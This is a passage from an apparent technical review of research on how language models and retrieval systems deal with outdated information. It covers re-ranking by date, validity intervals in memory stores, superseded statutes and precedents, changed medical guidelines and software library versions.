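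One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older version of the document named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one named the Boston Bruins. One prompt gave 16 July as the collection date for the newer version and 17 July for the older one. The other prompt had the two dates swapped and was otherwise identical.

Exchanging the collection dates of the older and newer versions of 595 pages lowered the share of correct answers by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77% to 28%. The models mostly switched to the older answer, apparently because its collection date now matched the date in the question. Four of the five also lost accuracy when the older version's collection date didn't match the question date but was closer to it than the newer version's. Telling the models not to choose by collection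 date hardly helped. Exchanging the dates had little effect when both were months after the question date.

This result is compatible with the small effect of dates in the experiment on single documents, where a model needed to know when a rule had changed. In this experiment, the model had two candidate answers and seems to have chosen between them by date, regardless of what the date meant. Adding collection dates to documents could therefore make a system's answers worse.

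The exchange affected the newest models much less. On 128 of the pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points. Reasoning before answering may partly explain this. It cut the loss in the open model Qwen3.5 from 30 points to 11, but another open model that reasons, Nemotron-3-Nano, still lost 52. Both proprietary models always reason, so Oh and colleagues could not test them without reasoning.

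Most of the models tested by Ahmed and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues date from 2024, so the exact rates they found probably do not apply to the best models of late 2026. But recent models still have trouble with search results, which are messier than the two short, clearly dated extracts from one page that Oh and colleagues used.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave 13 models difficult questions about fast-changing subjects and let them search the web. GPT-5.4 did best with 70% correct, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 65%. For each failure of these two, the researchers checked whether the search had found the necessary pages. They then had the model answer again with only those pages. If it succeeded, they put the other search results back, and a new failure meant that those results had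 misled it.

This kind of distraction was the main cause of failure in both models, ahead of failed searches. The test had only 144 questions, judging by the percentages, and the researchers chose hard ones, so the scores are a poor measure of everyday accuracy. The repeated runs are still good evidence that finding the current page does not guarantee a correct answer, even for strong models.

Some of the misleading pages were not outdated. Hu and colleagues give the example of who has won Album of the Year most often. An old page lists two sound engineers as tied with four wins each. A newer page names Taylor Swift, who leads only among performing artists. A model that always prefers the newest page would avoid the old page's mistake but wrongly answer Taylor Swift. In *HoH*, by contrast, nearly all the wrong passages are older than the right one, so picking the newest is enough. Hu and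 colleagues conclude that such benchmarks make the task look easier than it is.

Even an explicit correction does not fully cancel an old statement. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) describes a test with short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The test measured how likely a model was to continue with Thursday when the text went on to confirm the day. In the control text, Thursday was the day of a dinner, not the meeting. In eight of nine models, the ratio of Thursday's probability to Monday's was about 2 to 10 times as high after the correction as in the control. The models may still have preferred Monday in most cases, but an old value probably keeps more influence when the correction is on another page than when it is in the next sentence.

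### Ranking the current document first

If a model cannot be relied on to ignore an outdated document, the system can try to keep it out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker on collections with one current and two outdated documents for each case. It took the four documents most similar to the question and scored each as

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

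Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the text contains explicit language about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers when the system used similarity alone and when it used the re-ranker.

| Field and model | Correct dates: similarity alone | Correct dates: re-ranker | No dates: similarity alone | No dates: re-ranker |
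|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 54% | 67% | 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% | 75% | 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 56% | 60% | 57% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62% | 53% | 49% | 51% |

With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. These percentages appear to cover all cases in each field, including questions the model would have got wrong without any document, so they are not directly comparable with the poisoning rates above.

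The formula may also give too little weight to small differences in age. If a collection spans 40 years, a document that is six years newer gains only 0.5 × 6/40 = 0.075 points. An outdated document whose similarity is 0.16 higher would gain 0.08 points and still rank above it. In an earlier, simpler test, a rule based on recency reduced GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none, but the current document was always available and correctly dated.

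Without dates, the improvement was at most 4 points, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on medicine. When the researchers gave the documents incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four fields, and similarity alone did better.

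## Recording when a document or a stored memory stops applying

A re-ranker that uses publication dates can only estimate which documents still apply. A system can instead store the period in which each statement holds, with a link to whatever replaced it. Ordinary software and large models can easily apply an end date. The hard part is getting a correct one, because a person or program has to detect each change, match it to the right older statement and record it.

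### Two kinds of time

Database designers distinguish valid time, the period when a fact is true, from transaction time, the period when the system has the fact on record. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) traces the distinction to a 1985 taxonomy by Snodgrass and Ahn. SQL, the standard database language, has supported both since 2011.

Suppose a supplier raises a price from €10 to €12 on 1 March, but nobody enters the change in the buyer's system until 10 March. A store that keeps both kinds of time would then contain three rows:

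| Price | True from | True until | Entered | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 1 January | no end known | 1 January | 10 March |
| €10 | 1 January | 1 March | 10 March | still on record |
| €12 | 1 March | no end known | 10 March | still on record |

On 5 March, an assistant using this system would have given the price as €10, which was wrong but matched the records at the time. If someone asks on 20 March what the price was on 5 March, the assistant should answer €12. An auditor who wants to know why the buyer budgeted €10 on 5 March needs the first row. A system that stored only the date of entry would start the new price nine days late, so its answers about early March would stay wrong.

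*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the two times also distinguish a superseded fact from one that was never true. The guide recommends keeping both for agents that run for weeks or months, agents that auditors must be able to check, and decisions that depend on the past, such as which policy applied when someone signed a contract. For short-lived agents, it says a gradual preference for newer memories is enough.

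### Turning documents into dated facts

Web pages and company files rarely come with validity intervals, so a system has to infer them. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *NUGGETINDEX*, describe an index that stores single facts, which they call nuggets, instead of passages. It builds them in four stages:

1. A language model reads each sentence together with the one before it and extracts facts with a subject, a relation and a value, such as PayPal, chief executive, Alex Chriss.
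2. The system standardises names and relations, then gives each fact a key. The key includes the subject and the relation but not the value, so two facts with the same key and different values may be in conflict.
3. The system assigns an interval. A phrase such as "since 2019" sets the start, and without one the interval starts on the document's own date. It stays open unless the text gives an end. For Wikipedia and other sources with a revision history, the interval also ends when the statement disappears from a later version.
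4. The system compares facts that share a key. Some relations, such as board membership, can have several values at once. For the others, if a newer value has at least two independent sources, the system ends the old interval where the new one begins and changes the old fact's state from Active to Deprecated. If the evidence does not settle the matter, it marks both facts Contested.

In the PayPal case, a 2024 article that mentions Chriss as chief executive would produce a fact with no end date. Two reports that Enrique Lores took over on 1 March 2026 would set that day as the end date, and nobody would have to edit the old article.

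When a question arrives, the system first discards all Deprecated facts and all facts whose interval does not include the question date. It then ranks the rest by shared words and similarity. Outdated facts therefore cannot displace the current one from the top results.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the index on TimeQA, a collection of questions about facts that change over time, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers:

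| Method | Relevant facts in top 20 | Facts valid on the question date | Answers with inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 49.7% | 84.0% | 16.1% |
| Passages from within 180 days of the question date | 0.2% | 92.1% | 14.8% |
| Passages with a penalty for age | 0.2% | 92.1% | 14.8% |
| Single facts without intervals | 49.2% | 83.8% | 10.2% |
| NuggetIndex | 34.3% | 93.1% | 7.2% |

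The filter and the age penalty both use the document's date, but a biography written in 2020 may well answer a question about 1995. With the settings in this test, both methods found almost nothing, so outperforming them is not much of an achievement.

Compared with ordinary passages, which are a more useful baseline, NuggetIndex raised the share of valid facts by 9 points but found about a third fewer of the relevant ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the gain came with "no recall loss", but their own table contradicts this. The final answers also covered slightly fewer of the expected facts, 11.5% compared with 14.3%. When the researchers switched off the interval filter, the share of relevant facts found rose to 46.1%, so the filter was removing facts it should have kept. The default start date is a likely reason. If a document doesn't say when a fact began, the filter rejects that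 fact for any question about a date before the default.

The results support the intervals but not the Active and Deprecated states, which made no measurable difference. Only 84 of the 69,903 facts in the test were Deprecated.

In a separate check of the intervals, the system got 87% of start dates right to within 30 days. It detected only 67% of the endings, though the end dates it found were nearly always correct. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that many facts end without any sign in the text.

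### Memories that an assistant writes itself

Many assistants store notes about their users and projects and look them up in later conversations. The system writes this retrieval corpus itself, so there is no publisher to date or withdraw the notes. However, the system can compare each new statement with older ones as soon as it arrives.

Similarity is a poor basis for that comparison. In Yadav's test of 98 labelled pairs of statements, statements that contradicted an earlier one had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.81, and statements that repeated it averaged 0.80. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080", for example, alters a sentence less than rewording it does.

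MemStrata, a memory system from Yadav's company, uses a fixed rule instead. It extracts a subject, a relation and a value from each new statement and looks for a current entry with the same subject and relation. If the value differs, the system closes the old entry's interval, links it to the new entry and leaves it out of later searches.

Yadav tested the rule on four sets of 20 to 30 software facts, such as function names and version numbers. Each fact had an old and a new statement, both undated and identical except for the value. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answered 99% of the questions correctly with MemStrata. When Yadav switched off the rule, so that both statements stayed current, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as with ordinary similarity search.

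This drop is less surprising given that the model had two contradictory statements and no indication of which was newer. Much of the drop also came from the model declining to answer. When Yadav required the model with ordinary search to answer, it was right in 63–85% of cases and gave the old value in 15–40%. The experiment shows that a memory has to keep track of the order of statements, but not that it needs this particular design. *TEPA* (2026) compares memory systems on a public test of updated facts. A system that revoked old entries and a simple table that kept the last value for each key both scored 89%, while a memory that kept everything scored 58%.

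Such a rule works only if the system extracts the same subject and relation from both statements. MemStrata did this for about 97% of Yadav's function-name templates but only 44% of a set written in free prose. On that set it answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for ordinary search with a re-ranker. Yadav left the set out of the main results, arguing that it measured extraction and not the rule, but a user of the system would depend on both.

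Other systems let a language model decide whether an entry still applies. *MEMOIR* (2026) uses similarity and a simple contradiction detector only to propose pairs of entries. A model then judges each pair under three prompts, and the system retires the older entry if at least two verdicts favour replacement. A model can also make mistakes when it writes the update. Murshed found that the smaller of two models running the memory library Mem0 sometimes marked an entry as updated but left the old text in place.

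### Keeping retired values out of the prompt

A system could also leave the old entry in view and tell the model which entry is newer. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer. In one version, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

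That single substitution lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 100% to 44.6% and that of Qwen3 14B from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the old value. The facts were synthetic, and the updates often contradicted common knowledge. One made Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* in place of Beaumarchais. The models may therefore have given the old value because they had learned it in training, which can also happen when a fact changes in the real world.

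*Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Answers passed 76% of the time when the retrieved memories were clean and 6% of the time when they included harmful outdated ones. But the two rates come from different sets of answers, and the questions that bring up outdated memories may be harder. Poikarayil and colleagues changed only one statement, so their result is better evidence of cause.

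Giving a model an outdated value alongside the current one can make its answers less accurate, even when the text correctly says which is which. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 questions about current values. Accuracy was 95% when the model was given only the current value and 85% when it was given a sentence of the form "was A; is now B".

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, studied systems that save a model's internal state after it reads a text and reuse that state for later questions. When the text had changed and a correction accompanied the saved state, Llama 3.1 8B used the correction for about a third of the questions that required combining two facts. That share fell below a tenth once 512 revisions had accumulated.

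The safer design is to keep retired entries in storage and retrieve them only for questions about the past. Deleting or overwriting them would also keep them out of the prompt, but the system may then be unable to answer those questions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared six systems, including one in which a language model rewrote memories in place. That system answered every question about the current state correctly but only 42% of those about earlier states. Three of the other systems also answered every question about the current state correctly, and they scored at least 95% on questions about the past.

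### When an old value comes back

A rule that always accepts the latest statement fails when that statement repeats outdated information. For example, an assistant working on a software project may learn that a port number has changed from 8000 to 8080 and later open an old file that still gives 8000. Yadav simulated this in *When Old Facts Return* with 130 changes taken from software fixes. After the system received all the old statements and then all the new ones, 98.5% of its answers were correct. After it received the old statements again, only 10.8% were correct, because it treated each repetition as a new change and restored the old value.

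Yadav then added a guard that stops the system from restoring a retired value just because it appears again. Accuracy recovered to 97.7%, but the guard also blocks real returns to an earlier value. For example, a memory with this guard would still have listed Larry Ellison as the world's richest person after Elon Musk regained first place.

Yadav proves that no rule based only on the values and their order can always distinguish an old value that has been reread from one that has been restored. Suppose the system receives value A, then B, then A again. Someone may have reread an old file, in which case B is still correct, or someone may have restored A. The input is the same in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them.

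The system needs evidence of the change, such as a dated record that the team restored the old setting. Without it, the system has to assume one of the two histories or report that the correct one is unknown. The underlying mistake is to confuse the date on which a system reads a statement with the date on which the fact changed.

Yadav designed the guard after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases. The test also cannot show how often real assistants reread old statements. The 130 changes are the easy ones from a collection of 707 software fixes, because Yadav's extraction program rejected every fix it could not reduce to a change in a single value.

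### Remarks that cancel a memory without mentioning it

People seldom tell an assistant which of its notes are out of date. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The second remark does not mention cycling, but a commuting plan for that week should no longer include it. Chao and colleagues call it an implicit conflict when a later remark makes an earlier belief untenable but nobody points this out.

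They distinguish two types of conflict. In a direct conflict, both remarks concern the same thing. For instance, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg undermines the belief that the user cycles.

A language model wrote the test's pairs of remarks, a second model checked that the conflict in each pair was real and unstated, and human experts reviewed and edited the results. The researchers then hid each pair in a history of unrelated conversations up to 150,000 tokens long. They asked three questions about each of the 400 cases. The first asked directly whether the old belief still held. The second assumed that it did, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was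 a practical request, such as one for a commuting plan, that mentioned neither remark. The table averages results across the two types of conflict.

| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old belief | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
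| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models without a memory system. It usually recognised that a belief was outdated when asked about that directly, but it mostly accepted the old belief when a question assumed it. Like nearly all the systems, it did worse on propagated conflicts than on direct ones.

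Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user has got used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The assistant is meant to conclude that the user has moved away, but it could reasonably suspect a holiday instead, so the low scores may partly reflect caution. All the models in the table had appeared by March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

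Most memory systems did not help. LightMem, the best of the five existing ones, shows why. When the new remark arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. When it did not update the old entry, both versions stayed in memory. Zep scored 6%, even though *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes it as storing both kinds of time. End-date fields are of little use if the system does not detect that a belief has ended.

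CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, sorts memories into slots for matters such as health and routine. When a new remark arrives, a language model reviews the entries in the same slot and in others that the change might affect. The model labels each entry as still valid, out of date, in need of a new value or now uncertain. If a question relies on an outdated belief, the system blocks that assumption.

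This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although it remained well below Gemini on practical requests. The same team designed the test and the prototype, which may favour the prototype. *TRACE* (2026) describes a later system that scored 39% on the propagated conflicts by the paper's own measure, compared with 18% for the strongest other memory system.

### Conclusions that rest on a cancelled memory

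An assistant may also have stored conclusions that it drew from a memory before that memory expired. Wang and colleagues use the example of a hotel booking, where a memory about Hotel X supports a claim and a decision uses that claim. If the assistant then learns that the hotel is sold out on 10 January and updates only the memory, the claim and the decision remain in storage unchanged.

Their system, PACMI, stores these dependencies as links and follows them when a memory changes. It marks the hotel memory as superseded and the claim as needing verification, and keeps the decision only as history. Memories that do not depend on the hotel memory stay active, even if they cover a similar topic. For questions about the present, the search adds 0.12 to the score of an active memory and 0.04 to one that needs verification. It subtracts 0.10 from a historical memory and 0.22 from a superseded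 one.

The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when a reason no longer held.

The researchers wrote 100 cases with three questions each. PACMI answered 99% correctly, and the best alternative, which links related notes but does not track whether they are valid, answered 90%. The entire difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, the kind on which models in STALE also did worst. PACMI checks each question for such assumptions in a separate step, and without this step its errors on these questions rose from 3 to 50 out of 100.

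Following the dependencies made much less difference. Without this step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3 in 300 answers, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six older memories, and the answering model usually received the new information along with several of them, so it could often spot the problem itself. Following the dependencies might matter more in a memory with thousands of entries.

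The links also came from the researchers' annotations. A real assistant would have to infer from ordinary text which conclusions depend on which memories, and Wang and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem.

### When the list of replacements has gaps

Some publishers do record which document replaced which, but the lists that systems use are seldom complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when a language model relies on such a list to check another model's answers. They used the technical standards of the internet, known as RFCs, because the publisher's index records every replacement and its date. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote four answers to questions about which document specified something on a given date:

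| Answer cites | Date in the question | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The old document | After the replacement | No |
| The new document | After the replacement | Yes |
| The old document | Before the replacement existed | Yes |
| An older document that a newer one updated without replacing | After the update | Yes |

The last two answers reveal when a judge objects to every old document or to any document with a newer one beside it. In a pilot run, Qwen 2.5 32B identified 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on an earlier date.

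The four judges in the main test received the title, date and abstract of both documents, with no sentence in the abstracts that revealed the replacement. When they also received a line from a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so its entries for 24 of the outdated documents read "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught when the same incomplete record was worded or presented in four different ways.

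| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled as unverified | With a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

For these documents, every judge did better with no record than with an incomplete one. In most of the failures, the judges made no comment. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true but helped little. When the researchers deleted a different random half of the record, all four judges again caught fewer outdated citations.

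Labelling the record as unverified, or warning that it had gaps, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. With the "in force" wording, GPT-5.5 objected to none of the 48 documents that a newer one had merely updated. With the warning, it objected to 8, the same number as with no record. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two against each other in each case.

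The judges may also do worse on other kinds of documents. A new RFC often repeats much of its predecessor's title and abstract, and the judges apparently relied on this resemblance to detect replacements. When the titles differed, Gemma detected only 2 of 15 replacements, even without a record. An amendment to a contract may look nothing like the original. Shah and colleagues also deleted entries at random, whereas gaps in real records tend to follow patterns, and recent amendments are among the most likely to be missing.

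## Choosing the right version in law, medicine and software

In the tests with internet standards, the old document was the right source for some questions. Such questions are routine in some professions. A court usually judges an act by the statute in force on the day of the act, and a programmer has to write for the library version installed on the machine. A system that always prefers the newest source will get these cases wrong, even if its records are complete.

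### Statutes before and after an amendment

*Asking For An Old Friend* describes a test with 312 questions on German law. A language model compared successive versions of paragraphs from six statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act, and wrote cases whose outcome depended on the version. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 drafts and accepted fewer than half. The questions form three sets:

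- **After a recent amendment (115 questions).** A tenant objects to the termination of a lease by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before 1 January 2025 it would have needed a handwritten signature.
- **Before an amendment (113 questions).** In March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver who smells of alcohol, without asking the judge on duty. The order is unlawful, although an amendment that August would have allowed it.
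- **Before an amendment, with several provisions (84 questions).** In March 2020, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts, and the company loses €1.2 million. The auditor owes only €1 million, the limit at the time. The limit is now €1.5 million.

Each question gives the date of the events but does not mention that the law has changed.

The models answered on their own, with web search, and with two retrieval systems that searched dated versions of the statutes. Both systems extract the date from the question and keep only the versions in force on that date. One then finds paragraphs by similarity, while the other has the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The results table gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome.

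| Questions | Model | On its own | Web search | Dated statutes, by similarity | Dated statutes, by table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After amendment | GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| After amendment | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| Before amendment | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Before amendment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Before amendment | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
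| Before, several provisions | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Before, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Before, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

The results without search are hard to interpret. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can be right by luck. GPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome in 40% of the cases after an amendment, but its reasoning was not fully correct in any of them. The researchers had also told the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient. In this setting they provided no texts, which may explain why Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions in the second set.

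Web search helped the Claude models a good deal and the others little or not at all. It also worked better for recent law. When the researchers split the questions about earlier law at October 2014, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the later cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found no significant difference in the other settings and suggest that search engines favour current texts. Old texts may also be harder to find. Germany has no authoritative public archive of past consolidated statutes in machine-readable form, so the researchers relied on buzer.de, a privately run website.

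The two retrieval systems became substantially less accurate when the researchers removed the date filter for some of the questions. But the test suited the filter, because every question stated a date and came from the same collection the systems searched. Such a filter would also miss some legal exceptions. For example, if a German criminal statute changes between the act and the judgment, the court applies the milder version, which the filter may have discarded.

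Questions involving several provisions remained difficult even with dated statutes. With the table of contents, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on these questions almost as often as on those involving a single provision, but the share of answers with fully correct reasoning fell from 49% to 37%. With similarity search, the share of answers that applied the right version throughout fell from 73% to 52%.

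The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the difficulty of combining provisions that changed at different times. The similarity search may also have contributed to the second drop, because it used only the six best-matching passages and could miss a provision needed for the answer. The reasoning scores are less certain than the outcome scores because the language model that graded the answers agreed with a legal expert much more closely on the outcome than on which provisions applied.

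### Overruled precedents

Court decisions follow a different rule about time. In American federal courts, a new Supreme Court ruling on federal law generally applies to every case still open, even if the events happened before it. The Court confirmed this for civil cases in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). So a filter that selected precedents by the date of the events would often select the wrong one.

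A system also has to recognise when one decision has overruled another. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases. Each of the five models received the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, so the test measured how well it could read the opinion rather than recall it.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
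|---|---|---|
| Which case or cases did this decision overrule? | 73% | 71% |
| Did this decision overrule that earlier one? (always yes) | 42% | 75% |
| Did the earlier decision overrule this one? (always no) | 100% | 100% |

The two models failed on the second question in different ways. Gemini answered "unknown" in 131 cases and was wrong in only 5, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" in 3 and wrongly denied the overruling in 55. The perfect scores on the third question show little, because a model can answer it just by comparing the years of the two cases.

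The other three models did much worse. Qwen3 correctly answered only 2% of the first questions and 1% of the second. Since the opinions explicitly state that they overrule a case, scores this low may be due to a problem with the set-up.

GPT-5 identified 82% of the overrulings since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. Gemini's accuracy fell less, from 75% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the declines to training data dominated by modern legal writing, but the earliest period contains only 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got 6 right and Gemini 11.

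These were also the clearest cases. The list comes from the *Constitution Annotated*, an official reference work, and includes a decision only if a majority of the Court explicitly overruled it. It leaves out precedents that later decisions narrowed or discredited without overruling them.

### Superseded medical guidelines

A doctor treating a patient today will usually want the newest guideline from the relevant professional body. Older versions matter when someone reviews past treatment or interprets an old study.

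*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of knowledge. A language model searched about 23,000 articles for guidelines that had an earlier version by the same organisation on the same topic. It then listed the recommendations that had changed, and a second model checked them. This produced 721 questions, each with five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong ones, and "I don't know". The tested models answered from memory. The table leaves out invalid answers, so some rows don't add up to 100%.

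| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong option | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong recommendations would give 33%, so most of these errors probably come from the older guideline rather than from ignorance. GPT-4o gave the fewest outdated answers, but mainly because it declined to answer so many questions.

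"Current" here means the newest version in the collection, which sometimes dates from as early as 2008. The figures therefore don't show how often the models would give outdated advice by today's standards. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text, much as Cheng and colleagues found for recent versions of Wikipedia pages.

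The models were far less accurate on questions about superseded guidelines. The researchers changed the year in these questions to that of the older version, so the older recommendation was correct. They also tested two medical research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which let a model search the literature. The accuracies without tools differ from those in the first table because they come from a separate comparison.

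| Model and tool | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

Even the best combination correctly answered only about half the questions about older guidelines. In one failure the researchers examined, the model had found the right guideline, but a web search had added other documents that conflicted with it.

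In another test, models were asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether an old and a new recommendation applied. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right time in only 3.6% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 1.8%. The test was very strict, since a few stray answers among the 54 could make an otherwise correct case count as wrong. Models also had to accept the old recommendation for every year before the change, including years before it was issued.

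### Reviews that changed their verdict

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, used a different definition of outdated. Their questions come from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews the evidence on medical treatments and updates many of its reviews. Each review either supports a claim, refutes it or finds too little evidence. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 the updated review found evidence of a small benefit. Cochrane reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and its verdict changed on 512 of them.

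Eight models, most of them from 2024, gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all of them rely on outdated knowledge. But there were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would have produced the outdated one a third of the time. In 237 of the 512 cases, the outdated verdict was that there was too little evidence, which a cautious model might choose because it lacks the information. The multiple-choice test by Guan and colleagues is better evidence, because its extra wrong options help separate outdated knowledge from guessing.

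The study offers a plausible reason for outdated medical knowledge. The researchers searched the public training data of the model OLMo 2 for each review's title and found that older reviews appeared more often.

Adding the first search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to the prompt improved all five models tested this way. Their F1 scores, which combine two measures of accuracy, rose by 3 to 16 points but reached only 35 to 42 out of 100. The researchers did not search specifically for the latest Cochrane review, so some of these papers may not have contained the current verdict.

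### The version installed on the machine

Software libraries are collections of ready-made functions that programmers use in their own code. A new release can add functions, remove them or change the arguments they take. Many projects stay on an old release because upgrading may break other code. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 public files that list the libraries a project needs, and found versions several years old still in wide use.

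For a project that uses an older version of a library, the newest function can be the wrong answer. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) gives the example of a calculation that recent versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch can do with the function `torch.special.i0`. In versions from before PyTorch introduced the `torch.special` functions, the programmer has to use another library, SciPy. A coding assistant failed this task even though it could search the web.

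Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to complete calls in real code, name a function from its description and list a function's arguments from memory, all without tools or extended reasoning. The researchers compared functions that had stayed the same across all the versions with functions that had changed, appeared or disappeared:

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
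|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The gap was widest for the newest releases. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their scores on PyTorch, but the gap still grew at the same rate from release to release.

Adding a description of the required function improved the code-completion scores by 10 to 20 points, but also naming the installed version brought no further gain. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that current models are largely unable to use version numbers. This may be too strong, because unchanged functions outnumbered changed ones by about five to one in the code-completion task, and a version number cannot help with a function that never changed. If the reported average covers both groups, it could hide a small gain on the changed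 functions.

The models rarely chose a function that existed only in another version. They tended instead to use common functions that work in most versions, so a programmer may not notice the error. They mixed up versions more often when listing a function's arguments from memory, where roughly 6–14% of the arguments belonged to a different version.

### Deprecated functions and current documentation

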